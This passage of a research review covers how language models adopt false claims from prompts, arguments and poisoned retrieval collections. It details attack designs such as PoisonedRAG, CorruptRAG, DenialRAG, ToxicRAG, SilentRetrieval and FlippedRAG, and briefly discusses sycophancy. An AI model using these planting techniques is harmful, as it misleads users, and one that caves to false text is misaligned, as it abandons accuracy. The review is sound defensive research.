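| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

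When given only the sentence, every model except Llama followed it almost regardless of how well known the subject was. When the conversation also contained the model's own answer, Gemini's behavior hardly changed, but the other models followed the sentence less, especially on well-known subjects.

These rates include many questions that the models got wrong unaided, so they don't measure how often a model changed a correct answer to a false one. Unaided, GPT-5.5 answered 62.0% of the questions correctly and DeepSeek V3 answered 39.6%. In the version with its own answer, about a quarter of DeepSeek's replies gave neither answer, so it kept its original answer less often than its low rates there suggest.

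Another version of the test allows a fairer comparison. A single message contained the model's earlier answer and then the false sentence. Jeripity Venkata reports these results separately for the questions each model had got right. GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer to 98.2% of them, Gemini to 96.2%, Claude to 93.2%, DeepSeek to 77.5% and Llama to 56.6%. Gaps in knowledge don't explain the high rates for at least GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude.

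Llama's resistance was partly due to how the program chose false answers. Some were impossible, such as an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the US senator Rand Paul. But in most cases where Llama rejected the sentence alone, it could already give the right answer.

### When the correct passage is there too

A search usually returns several pages, and some may be right. *MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a correct passage helps. Its dataset has 959 multiple-choice questions, each with an option to say that there isn't enough information. One question asks for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015. A correct statement gives that figure, a false one gives the 2016 figure as though it applied in 2015, and a third correctly gives the 2016 figure for 2016. The false statement and the true but irrelevant one support the same wrong option.

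Wang and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They scored each model only on questions it had answered correctly when the prompt contained no statement. The table shows the average share of these questions on which the models switched to the wrong option.

| Statements supplied | Misleading statement is true but about another case | Misleading statement is false |
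|---|---|---|
| Misleading statement alone | 29.3% | 75.4% |
| Correct statement first, misleading one second | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| Misleading statement first, correct one second | 1.4% | 38.1% |

The correct statement removed almost all the harm done by the true but irrelevant one. With the false statement, the order of the two made a nearly tenfold difference. Wang and colleagues put both statements after the question, so they could not tell whether the first statement had more influence because it came first or because it was nearest the question. If the effect is due to coming first, an attacker's page that ranks above the correct one would be more likely to be fetched, and the model would also be more likely to follow it.

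The true but irrelevant statements alone misled models on almost three in ten questions that the models could answer unaided, though the average without one model, OLMo-2-13B, is 20.6%. In a separate test on 200 questions, models recognised only 62.4% of these statements as not applying to the question. Even for those they recognised, they chose the wrong option 20.3% of the time when answering. An attacker could presumably exploit this without publishing anything false, and a filter that checked whether each sentence was true would let the text through.

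Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, studied disagreements among supplied texts on a larger scale. Their dataset, ContextConflict, has 5,781 items covering six kinds of conflict, and 1,004 of the items involve misinformation. For some of these, they took scientific claims with real evidence and had GPT-5 write conflicting evidence in the same style, including citations like those in research papers. On the misinformation items, GPT-5 reached the right conclusion 61.5% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 54.6%, the open-weight gpt-oss-120b 51.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 38.6%. These accuracy scores include questions that the models might have got wrong even without false evidence.

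Yang and colleagues also scored "faithfulness", the share of claims in a response that the supplied texts support. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest accuracy of these four models and the highest faithfulness, at 89.9%. A claim copied from a false text counts as faithful, so an operator who monitors only whether answers match their sources could miss this kind of attack.

Another study also found a bias towards earlier evidence, this time when models summarised texts that disagreed. The researchers estimated how much each text contributed to the summary. When Llama-3.1-8B summarised documents about different people or things with the same name, the first document accounted for 69.0% of the total. These items had about three documents each, so an even share would have been roughly a third. This agrees with the order effect in MisleadQA, although neither experiment tested long documents with a false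 claim buried in them.

### Prior knowledge and changing facts

Most studies find that models are less likely to follow false text about subjects that appeared often in their training data. The PopQA results for well-known subjects fit this pattern, as do Du and colleagues' results for the one Pythia model they examined closely. Fouilhé and colleagues found the effect for countries in 17 of their 31 models, but it disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models. They suggest that a model trained on far more data may store even rare facts firmly enough that frequency no longer matters. However, they measured frequency in a general collection of text, which may not match the Qwen3 models' training data.

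The final stages of training, which turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, can also raise or lower resistance. In tests by Fouilhé and colleagues, these stages made the Qwen3 models give the true answer 12.7 percentage points less often on average when a false statement was present. The instruction-following versions of Ministral-3 gave it 20.9 points more often.

Studies disagree on whether a model's resistance to false text depends on how often the fact in question changes. In the experiments that Augenstein summarises, manipulated text changed models' answers about static facts more easily than their answers about changing ones. This is strange, because a passage that names a new prime minister is much more likely to be right than one that names a new author for an old book. How often a fact changes also predicted a model's response better than the popularity of its subject did.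 Jeripity Venkata tested this on the PopQA questions, using the number of edits to the subject's Wikidata entry to estimate change. Popularity strongly predicted resistance, but the number of edits did not predict it.

The two studies may have measured different things. PopQA contains few facts that change, and edits to a person's whole entry are weak evidence of whether one fact in it has changed. The experiments in Augenstein's summary included changing and disputed facts, and used a version of the persuasion score instead of counting adopted answers. On present evidence, popularity is a reasonable guide to resistance for stable facts, but it is unclear what best predicts resistance for other facts.

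Models may respond differently to real documents than to these short constructed statements. Augenstein's group collected real web evidence for and against various claims, and found that artificial datasets exaggerate how often models reject what they read. Models used text from fact-checking sites the most, which Augenstein attributes to its direct and assertive language. They used long documents less faithfully. References to outside sources were only weakly related to how much a model used a text, so an attacker may gain little by adding citations.

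### Arguing with a model over several turns

In a conversation, an attacker can respond to the model's objections and try again. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on MMLU-Pro exam questions in subjects such as law, health and engineering. If a model first answered correctly, a simulated user spent three turns arguing for a plausible wrong option; otherwise the user argued for the right one. GPT-4o mini had written most of the arguments in advance, using six techniques that included evidence, logic, expert opinion and emotional appeals. In a seventh version, the user only repeated the claim.

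After each turn, the researchers asked the original question again and then removed that exchange, so that the conversation contained no sign of the testing. The table shows the results for some of the models after three turns, averaged over the seven versions.

| Model | Correct at the start | Correct after misleading arguments | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
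| GPT-4o | 55.9% | 27.3% | 51.1% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.1% | 12.4% | 71.3% | 96.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.4% | 1.3% | 96.7% | 98.7% |
| Average of all nine | 38.9% | 8.6% | 79.3% | 93.2% |

GPT-4o kept 48.9% of the answers it had right before anyone argued with it. Tan and colleagues describe 27.32% as the share of cases in which it kept its correct answer, but that figure is a share of all the questions, including the 44% that GPT-4o initially got wrong.

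The last column, read with the others, helps to show whether a model can tell good arguments from bad ones. A model that can would have a high rate of corrections and a low rate of abandoned answers. GPT-4o accepted 85.3% of the corrections and 51.1% of the misleading claims, so it had some ability to tell them apart. Llama-3.1-8B accepted nearly all of both. The comparison isn't exact, because a model is probably less confident about the questions it gets wrong and so easier to persuade on them.

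Most of the effect came in the first turn. Offering evidence made little difference with the seven open-weight models. Over the exam questions and a second set about safety, they abandoned 76.0% of their correct answers when the user only repeated the claim, and 74.0% when the user offered evidence. With GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, evidence raised the rate from 32.2% to 40.9%.

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, used a similar procedure with up to four persuasive turns and six models. Their yes-or-no questions covered general knowledge (from the BoolQ dataset), medical research (from PubMedQA) and whether a text was hateful. They kept only questions on which GPT-4o was at least 95% confident, to avoid mistaking existing doubt for persuasion.

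After each turn they, too, asked the question separately and left that question and its answer out of the conversation. They took the model's answer from the probabilities of its first token, not from its reply to the argument, because a model can reject an argument in its reply and still give the answer the argument supports when asked directly. It could presumably also agree politely and then give its original answer. Studies that score only the reply would misjudge both cases.

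GPT-4o mini scored 84.0% for robustness on the general knowledge questions, compared with 45.3% for Llama 3.3-70B and 4.3% for Llama 3.2-3B. All six models scored lower on the medical questions, where GPT-4o mini fell to 42.9% and the average was 18.0%. Asking models to state their confidence with each answer reduced average robustness in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset.

Huang and colleagues define robustness as 100% minus the share of all questions on which the model began with the right answer and ended with the wrong one. Questions that the model got wrong at the start therefore count towards its robustness score. This may partly explain why the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 scored higher on medical questions than the 72-billion-parameter version (28.8% against 17.2%), since a model that gets more questions right at the start has more right answers to lose.

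The results for GPT-4o mini show how much the choice of questions matters. In one study, it abandoned 71.3% of its correct answers to hard exam questions. It got most of those questions wrong, and some of its correct answers may have been guesses. In the other study, it changed from right to wrong on only 16.0% of the general knowledge questions, which were easy for a related model.

In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) had four models try to persuade one another of false facts. GPT-4o resisted far better than the three smaller models. No technique worked best for every subject. When GPT-4o was the listener, a message in the voice of a recognised scholar worked well for a false claim about the city where a writer had worked, while a long list of superficial arguments worked better for a claim about an art society's official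 language. For every model, persuasion succeeded less often when the researchers reworded the question about the false fact, so some listeners had picked up the wording of the claim without applying it to an equivalent question.

None of these conversations involved the most recent models. The nearest equivalent is the test in which Jeripity Venkata showed models a source that contradicted their earlier answer. On well-known subjects, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the false answer about 71% of the time after a single sentence with no argument. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) measured persuasion between newer models in multi-agent systems. Claude Opus 4.6's attempts to persuade Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a strong effect in one setting, little or none in two others, and a negative effect in a fourth.

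### A user's pressure and a third party's text

A model that gives way in an argument is yielding to its user. Researchers call the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy sycophancy, and often attribute it to training that rewards replies people like. In an attack through a web page, the user hasn't expressed a view about the height of Mont Blanc, so accepting the false figure doesn't make the model more agreeable, and the model has to treat the page as evidence.

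In persuasion studies, the model may give the answer the user has been pressing for, so high success rates don't show how often a planted page would succeed. This can happen even when the question is asked outside the recorded conversation and nobody will reply to the answer, because the user's arguments are still in the context.

Experiments with a single passage are also an imperfect test of how models treat a third party's text. In the PopQA tests, the false sentence had no named source and appeared in the user's own message, so a model could reasonably take it as something the user believed or wanted it to assume. To separate the user's influence from the third party's, a researcher would have to present the same false claim as the user's opinion, as a quotation from a web page and as a search result, with everything else unchanged, which none of these experiments did.

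Huang and colleagues varied the stated identity of the persuader. Adding a claim of authority barely changed GPT-4o mini's robustness on general knowledge, which went from 84.0% to 82.5%, but it raised Mistral 7B's from 8.9% to 27.4%. The apparent source seems to matter, but its effect on one model may be the opposite of its effect on another.

### Obeying a passage or being misled by it

The main limitation of all these experiments is that a model that gives the false answer may simply be doing what the prompt asked. Nguyen and colleagues' example of new information in the context is a request to pretend that the official language of Austria is Tagalog. A model that then answers "Tagalog" will show a large shift in its answers, but only because it followed the instruction. The same problem arises, less obviously, when a passage is followed by a question, because this is the standard form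 of a reading comprehension exercise, in which the right answer is whatever the passage states.

The wording of the task also has a large effect. Jeripity Venkata gave the five models the same 100 questions and false sentences under two instructions. When told to answer only from the document, all five gave the false answer at or near 100% of the time. When told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 gave it 6.1% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 7.6%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 11.8%, Llama 4 Maverick 50.6% and DeepSeek V3 70.8%. The second instruction also warned that the document might contain errors, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from the warning.

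Gemini's results are the clearest example. It followed false sentences about well-known subjects in over 94% of cases, even after giving its own answer. It could still produce the right answers when told to, so it was apparently deferring to the text by default. Determining whether such a model ever believed the false sentence requires evidence from inside the model.

Wang and colleagues told their six models to use only statements that applied to the question and not to correct them from outside knowledge. When the only statement supplied was false, following the instruction meant giving the false answer, and the models did so 69.4% of the time. When a false and a correct statement appeared together, following the instruction meant declining to answer. The models declined 44.5% of the time, up from 1.7% without the instruction. The instruction also lowered accuracy when only the correct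 statement was supplied, from 98.7% to 91.3%.

An operator may have good reasons for such an instruction. For example, a company whose chatbot answers from product manuals wants it to follow the manual over what the model learned in training. If an attacker alters the manual, the chatbot will repeat the error, and the fault lies in the document collection. Most people who ask a chatbot about Mont Blanc give no instruction either way. The prompts nearest to that case contained only a false sentence and a question, and the models nearly always followed the sentence.

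The strongest evidence that a model has been misled is that it repeats a false claim from the prompt after being told to rely on its own knowledge. DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick did this many times. They couldn't have answered some of the questions anyway, but even on the best-known subjects, DeepSeek followed the false sentence 39.4% of the time and Llama 27.3%, despite this instruction.

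## Experiments that plant false documents for retrieval

The prompt experiments left out the search step, in which a false page about Mont Blanc would have to outrank other documents to be retrieved. Since 2024, researchers have tested retrieval and answering together by adding false documents to a collection, asking a question and checking the answer.

### PoisonedRAG and its two conditions

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the design that most later studies follow. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then writes texts meant to make the system give that answer whenever someone asks the question. The attacker can add texts to the collection the system searches but can't read the collection or query the model that gives the answers. In the harder, "black-box" version, the attacker has no access to the retriever either.

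The retriever uses two encoders, f_Q and f_T, to turn the question and each text T into lists of numbers. It then scores how similar the lists are:

s(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

The k texts with the highest scores go into the model's context. If D is the original collection and Γ is the set of planted texts, each planted text P should satisfy two conditions:

- Retrieval condition: P ∈ TopK(Q; D ∪ Γ)
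- Generation condition: LLM(Q; {P}) = R

The retrieval condition requires P to be among the k highest-scoring texts for Q. The generation condition requires the model to answer R when P is the only text provided as context. The two conditions correspond roughly to the two factors in Lewis and colleagues' formula.

It can be difficult to write a text that the retriever ranks highly and that also leads the model to the false answer. The retriever will rank a copy of the question highly because the wording is the same, but the copy contains no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from two parts. One part was a passage of about 30 words supporting the false answer. GPT-4 wrote this passage, and tried again if a model that read it didn't give that answer. This took fewer than three attempts on average. In the black-box version, the other part was the question, placed in front of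 the passage. An attacker with access to the retriever could tune the wording of this part, but the tuning made little difference to the results.

The researchers took 100 questions from each of three datasets. The system searched 2.7 million Wikipedia passages for Natural Questions, 5.2 million for HotpotQA (whose questions require combining facts) and 8.8 million web passages for MS MARCO. The researchers planted five texts for each question, and the system retrieved five texts per question. Across eight models, including GPT-4, PaLM 2 and several versions of Llama 2, the black-box attack succeeded on 88% to 99% of questions.

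Zou and colleagues also tested texts that were not designed to satisfy both conditions. The table shows the results for PaLM 2 on Natural Questions.

| Planted text | Planted texts retrieved | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| An order to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| The question, then the false passage | 96% | 97% |

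The order succeeded less often than the full attack, but the retriever also found it less often, so the comparison doesn't show that PaLM 2 was more likely to repeat a false claim than to follow an order. On HotpotQA, where the retriever found nearly all the planted texts of both kinds, the order succeeded 93% of the time and the full attack 99%.

### What the 97% measured

The system retrieved as many texts per question as the attacker had planted, so when it found 96% of the planted texts, they made up 96% of the texts given to PaLM 2. On HotpotQA, they made up 100%. In most trials, the model therefore received several versions of the false claim and nothing that contradicted it. These conditions resemble the prompt experiments that supplied only a false sentence, which models nearly always followed. PoisonedRAG's main contribution was to show that five short texts could make up nearly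 all the results of a search through millions.

The success rate also includes questions that the system got wrong without an attack. Before the attack, it answered 70% of the Natural Questions items correctly. Even so, if only three of the 100 attacks failed, the attacks must have changed at least 67 of the 70 correct answers.

The scoring is a larger concern because Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the reply, even if the reply rejected it. When they read the replies themselves, the success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%, while the rate against PaLM 2 rose by one point. Later researchers who used the same scoring method with other models and documents may have overestimated success by more.

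### From five documents to one

Planting five texts per question takes more access than planting one, and an operator is more likely to notice it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argued that PoisonedRAG works only when the retrieved texts include more planted ones than correct ones. They examined 50 questions from Natural Questions, and most had fewer than three relevant texts in the top five. Their attack, CorruptRAG, plants one text per question.

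Like PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG begins the planted document with the question. The document then names the correct answer, states that the sources supporting it are outdated, and claims that newer data supports the false answer. One version uses a fixed template. In the other, a language model rewrites the template as ordinary prose so that it can also affect related questions. The attacker has to know the correct answer, but can usually get it by asking the system beforehand.

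Two attacks from 2026 give more elaborate reasons for rejecting the correct answer. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) used a passage of at most 100 words that states the false answer, calls the correct one a misconception, explains how earlier sources made the mistake, and ends by appealing to official records. One question asks how many episodes are in the fourth season of the television series *Chicago Fire*. The correct answer is 23, but the planted passage gives 24 and attributes the lower figure to summaries that counted a two-part finale as one episode.

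In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) instead had a model write a short history of how the answer supposedly changed. The document states that the correct answer used to be standard, describes invented events that overturned it, and lists institutions that supposedly now support the false answer. For a question about who played Mr Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*, the document uses an invented discovery of studio contracts to reassign the role from Greg Wise to Hugh Grant. Before planting a document, the attacker tests it on another model and revises it if that model doesn't give the false answer.

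Lu and colleagues compared these approaches by planting one document per question. They also included AuthChain, which supports a false answer with invented evidence and authorities. The table gives the range of success rates across four models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B.

| Planted document | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain false claim (PoisonedRAG) | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
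| Update, fixed template (CorruptRAG) | 47–58% | 39–49% | 28–45% |
| Update, rewritten as prose (CorruptRAG) | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
| Invented evidence and authorities (AuthChain) | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
| Invented history of a change (ToxicRAG) | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

PoisonedRAG succeeded far less often with one planted document than with five, but it still succeeded on at least a fifth of the questions. Planted text therefore doesn't have to make up most of the retrieved text, although the attack works better when it does.

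The longer narratives succeeded far more often than a plain claim with all four models on all three datasets. ToxicRAG's lead over AuthChain and CorruptRAG is much less certain. Each figure comes from a single run, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks may not have been tested on the same 100 questions. When they reran ToxicRAG on Llama 3 8B with the same stated settings, as part of a comparison of retrievers, its success rate on Natural Questions was 71% instead of 88%. That 17-point drop is more than three times ToxicRAG's lead over AuthChain with that model.

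On MS MARCO, PoisonedRAG's documents were retrieved more often than ToxicRAG's but changed the models' answers less often. The top five texts included a planted document for 88% of questions with PoisonedRAG and only 66% with ToxicRAG, probably because PoisonedRAG's text begins with the question. ToxicRAG still succeeded on 61% to 63% of all questions, so the models seem to have given its false answer almost every time they received a planted document. With PoisonedRAG, they did so less than half the time.

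### Do stronger models yield to an explained contradiction?

A model that can answer a question correctly might reject a document that merely asserts a wrong answer but accept one that also rebuts the likely objection. If so, better models would be less vulnerable to plain false claims but remain vulnerable to DenialRAG and similar attacks. Zhurekbay and colleagues provide the best test of this idea because they ran five single-document attacks on eight models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5, and kept only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack.

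The table averages their results over the same three datasets, with 100 questions from each. They describe "direct injection", a simple baseline, as assertive in one place and instruction-style in another, so it doesn't clearly belong to either category.

| Model | Plain claim (PoisonedRAG) | Invented authorities (AuthChain) | Update (CorruptRAG) | Explained denial (DenialRAG) | Direct injection |
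|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 67% | 85% | 77% | 90% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 79% | 72% | 86% | 87% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51% | 73% | 80% | 85% | 87% |
| GPT-5 mini | 47% | 60% | 77% | 74% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 52% | 46% | 52% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 44% | 52% | 52% | 37% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 63% | 84% | 69% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 38% | 79% | 40% | 55% |

Zhurekbay and colleagues class the first four models in the table as cheaper and the other four as frontier models. DenialRAG's lead over a plain claim averages 29 percentage points on the cheaper models but about 10 on the frontier models. The lead disappears on GPT-5.5, with DenialRAG at 40% and the plain claim at 41%. The frontier models resisted DenialRAG's explained denial much more than the cheaper models did, but the difference was smaller for the plain claim.

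CorruptRAG kept its lead over a plain claim, which was about 22 points in both groups and 38 points on GPT-5.5. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that a model can check a denial against what it already knows but cannot do the same for a claim that the world has changed since its training.

But the experiment doesn't establish this explanation. CorruptRAG and DenialRAG both name the correct answer and dismiss older sources, and their texts differ in several ways besides "outdated" versus "mistaken". Some of the facts also can't change, such as the number of episodes in a season that has already been broadcast. If the explanation is right, models should resist false updates to these facts and accept them for facts that do change, but Zhurekbay and colleagues don't report results for the two kinds of fact separately.

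Some of CorruptRAG's success on GPT-5.5 may also come from the scoring, which again counted any reply containing the false answer as a successful attack. Even "older sources say 23 and newer ones say 24" would have counted. A document that discusses both answers seems more likely to produce such a reply than one that gives only the false answer.

The division into cheaper and frontier models is rough too. GPT-4o is older than GPT-5 mini, and on these questions GPT-5.2 was more vulnerable than GPT-4o to all five attacks. Direct injection succeeded 45% of the time on GPT-4o, 94% on GPT-5.2 and 55% on GPT-5.5.

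### How much the explanation adds

Zhurekbay and colleagues also removed parts of the DenialRAG passage to see which ones mattered. They used four models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash). Averaged over these models and the three datasets, the full passage succeeded 75% of the time. Removing every denial of the correct answer lowered the rate to 58%.

They conclude that the attack works because it explains why the correct answer should be rejected. But when they replaced the explanation with a single sentence denying the correct answer, the passage still succeeded 71% of the time, so about three-quarters of the benefit came from the denial itself. Naming the correct answer also helped, since a passage that described a correction without saying what had been corrected succeeded 67% of the time.

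GPT-5 mini was an exception. It gave the false answer 55% of the time with no denial, 61% with the bare denial and 74% with the full passage, so most of the increase came from the explanation. Perhaps a denial without an explanation is less effective on more capable models than on weaker ones, but one model is weak evidence for that, and GPT-5.5 wasn't part of this test.

When the DenialRAG passage was always in the context, adding up to 19 other passages hardly changed its success rate against Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The rate stayed between 83% and 93% on Natural Questions. The passage's position among five passages made no clear difference either. Order mattered much more in MisleadQA, perhaps because its prompts paired the false statement with a correct one, whereas a search often returns passages on the right subject that don't contain the answer.

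### Small collections and large ones

The collection a false document is added to affects both its chance of being retrieved and the evidence it competes with. Lu and colleagues used only the passages that the datasets' creators had marked as relevant to the 100 chosen questions, rather than the full collections. This left 115 to 127 passages for Natural Questions, 200 for HotpotQA and 9,139 for MS MARCO. They then added 100 planted documents, one per question, to the same collection.

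The planted documents made up almost half of the Natural Questions collection and a third of the HotpotQA collection. On Natural Questions, they also filled almost half of the top five places, even though only one had been written for each question. The other planted documents were about unrelated subjects but took places that genuine passages could have filled.

A tiny collection can also make the attack harder in one way. The researchers kept the relevant passages, so the correct answer was probably in the context more often than it would be in a search of millions of passages. This may partly explain why PoisonedRAG's single document succeeded on only 30% of Natural Questions items with Llama 3.1 8B in this test, compared with 56% in the test by Zhurekbay and colleagues. The two teams also used different retrievers and scoring methods, so their success rates can't be compared directly.

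*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) provides the best evidence on how size affects an attack. The method starts with the passage that the search already ranks first for a question. A program swaps words in the passage, using the retriever's parameters to keep it close to the question. A language model then adds a sentence in the same style that contains the false claim. Qian planted one document for each of 3,452 questions, and GPT-4 judged whether each reply endorsed the false answer.

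The table shows the results with Llama 2 7B as Qian enlarged the collection with samples from Wikipedia.

| Passages in the collection | Planted document in the top ten | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 86.4% | 59.8% |
| 361,000 | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| 1 million | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| 5 million | 79.3% | 49.1% |
| 10 million | 77.8% | 46.2% |
| 21 million | 74.2% | 41.5% |

A collection 210 times larger reduced the success rate by 18 points. An attacker with a single document can still change many answers drawn from a collection the size of Wikipedia, though far fewer than PoisonedRAG's 97%. Qian attributes part of the decline to genuine passages that compete with the planted one once the model reads it. But the middle column counts planted documents in the first ten results, and the model read only five, so some planted documents may have ranked below the top five and never reached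 the model.

Qian also reran PoisonedRAG with one document per question in the collection of 361,000 passages. The false answer appeared in 64.3% of replies, but GPT-4 classified only 48.2% of all replies as endorsing it. Every success rate that counts replies containing the false answer, including those for DenialRAG, may therefore overstate how often the model endorses that answer.

SilentRetrieval requires more access than the other single-document attacks because the attacker needs the retriever's parameters. When Qian planted documents tuned for one retriever in systems that used five others, the average success rate fell from 57.5% to 39.3%. Qian tested no models more recent than the generation of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and even with these the attack sometimes failed to change well-established constants such as the speed of light. About 18% of the failures occurred because the model kept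 to what it had learned in training.

A planted document also has to stay in the collection until someone asks the question it targets. Qian asked ten people with experience in language research to rate 600 documents, and they flagged as suspicious 56.7% of PoisonedRAG's texts, 14.7% of his own and 7.3% of genuine passages. Opening with the question is PoisonedRAG's most effective technique, but it may be one reason the raters flagged its texts. None of these studies tested documents against the checks that a real wiki or company archive applies, so they measure what happens after an attacker has got a document in.

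### Guessing the question

PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG and DenialRAG put the exact wording of the question into the planted text. A real attacker would rarely know that wording, because people might ask how high Mont Blanc is, how tall it is, or what the altitude of the highest mountain in the Alps is.

In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a question's wording an attacker needs to get a planted document retrieved. They searched two collections, SciFact (5,183 scientific documents) and NFCorpus (3,633 documents on health and nutrition), by combining keyword matching with similarity of meaning. A single planted document containing the full question reached the top ten results for every SciFact question and 88.9% of NFCorpus questions.

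An attacker who can guess a question's subject and a few likely terms may not need the exact question. The researchers planted five documents for each of 162 longer SciFact questions. When the documents contained two randomly chosen words from the question, about a fifth of its significant words, at least one planted document reached the top ten results for 39.5% of questions. With four words, this rose to 89.5%.

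This result is encouraging for an attacker, but it comes from collections of a few thousand documents, where few other texts compete with one that shares four unusual words with a question. No model generated answers in this study either. When the attacker knew the full wording of the questions, correct evidence remained in the top ten for more than half of them, so a model might still have answered correctly.

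Like Lu and colleagues, Sung and colleagues planted documents for all of the questions at once, and some appeared in the results for questions they weren't written for. On NFCorpus, one retriever returned a document planted for that question in 80.5% of cases, but it returned at least one planted document in 96.6%. An attacker who targets a single fact wouldn't benefit from documents planted for other questions, so tests that share one small collection among many attacks may overstate how common retrieval failures would be in practice.

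### Agents that search the open web

Some products now search the web many times for a single request. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on these systems, which plan their research, read pages and write a report with citations. The agent writes its own queries and changes them as it reads, so an attacker can't copy the user's question into a page and expect the page to match the agent's queries. A commercial search engine ranks the pages, and the agent may look for a second source before it accepts a claim.

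An attacker can edit a page that already ranks well instead of trying to get a new one to rank. Luo and colleagues describe a study called WARP, in which researchers changed about 13 words on a page of user-written content, such as a forum thread, that research agents often fetched. The agents retrieved the altered page in 57% to 76% of runs and cited it in 38% to 51% of their reports, though a citation doesn't prove that the report adopted the false claim. The researchers tested three open-source agents by intercepting and altering their search results, so no false text appeared on the live web.

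Other studies place the false page directly among the search results. SafeSearch inserted one unreliable website into real results and recorded success rates of up to 90.5%. Like the prompt experiments, this does not test whether a search would retrieve the page. Breadcrumbing reports that an agent's follow-up and cross-checking often dilute the influence of a single false page, but that the attack becomes much stronger if the attacker can add one entry to the results of every query. Few attackers could do that without controlling an advertising slot or part of the search service.

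Cross-checking helps less when the false pages support one another. HAE-GEO built a collection of 72,039 genuine pages and added 770 false ones at each of three levels, from isolated pages to groups of pages that cited each other. Ten agents became worse at recognising suspicious evidence when the false pages agreed. Searching in several steps made the agents more likely to resist the false evidence in the end, but no better at spotting it.

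An attacker may also be able to influence what an agent looks for. Luo and colleagues tested pages that introduced an invented measure for comparing products, without giving commands or arguing directly for the attacker's product. In 3,520 offline runs, the product became the agent's top choice in 16% to 28% of reports. Prompt injection had almost no effect with the same number of planted pages. The invented measure changed a recommendation, which has no single right answer, but an agent researching a fact could presumably also adopt a false definition or method of measurement.

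None of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed planted false content and traced it through to a commercial product's report. Even the WARP researchers only analysed which pages OpenAI's and Google's research agents retrieved and cited.

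## Attacks on a model's stance on contested questions

In tests by Luo and colleagues, an invented product measure changed which product an agent recommended, although no tester could have marked the new recommendation wrong. An attacker could similarly change a model's stance on a political question, such as whether schools should use corporal punishment. The attacker may not need to invent anything, because documents that argue for their side usually exist already. They only have to make the search return those documents instead of the ones that disagree.

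### Promoting real documents

In *FlippedRAG*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) placed documents from ProCon.org, a website that sets out both sides of public controversies, in a collection of about 500,000 documents. They chose 30 topics to attack. For each question, the system passed the three highest-ranked documents to a model. The attacker could alter a few documents and query the system without limit, but knew nothing about its retriever.

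To push a document up the ranking, the attacker first has to learn what the hidden retriever favours. Chen and colleagues asked the system to copy out the text it had retrieved for a set of ordinary questions. (In a pilot in March 2025, ChatGPT with web search also did this when asked, though the researchers did not attack it.) They then trained a substitute retriever, called a surrogate, to imitate the hidden one. Training reduced the average of

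−log [ R(q, d₊) / (R(q, d₊) + Σ R(q, d₋)) ]

where R is the surrogate's relevance score, d₊ is a document that the system retrieved for question q, and each d₋ is one that it ranked lower or that the researchers sampled from elsewhere. The value falls as the surrogate scores the retrieved document higher than the others. After training, the surrogate's top ten results overlapped with the real retriever's by 57% to 63%.

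The attacker can inspect the surrogate's internal calculations and use them to find a short string of words that raises a document's score. Chen and colleagues put such a string at the start of three to ten documents per topic, all of which already argued for the chosen side, and left the arguments unchanged.

### Measuring the shift

Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, labelled each answer as opposed (0), neutral (1) or supportive (2). Chen and colleagues calculated two measures from these labels. The opinion manipulation success rate is the share of answers that moved towards the attacker's side, including those that moved only from opposed to neutral. The average stance variation is the mean change in score in the attacker's direction.

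Suppose an attacker wants support on ten questions. Three answers move from opposed to neutral, one moves from opposed to supportive, one moves from neutral to opposed, and the rest stay the same. The success rate is 40%, and the average variation is (3 + 2 − 1)/10 = 0.4.

Answers can also change by chance, so the researchers asked the same questions twice with no attack. The table compares the results for a system that used the Contriever retriever, averaged over attacks for and against each topic.

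| Model | Moved towards target, attack | Average variation, attack | Moved towards target, no attack | Average variation, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 0.68 | 6.7% | −0.03 |
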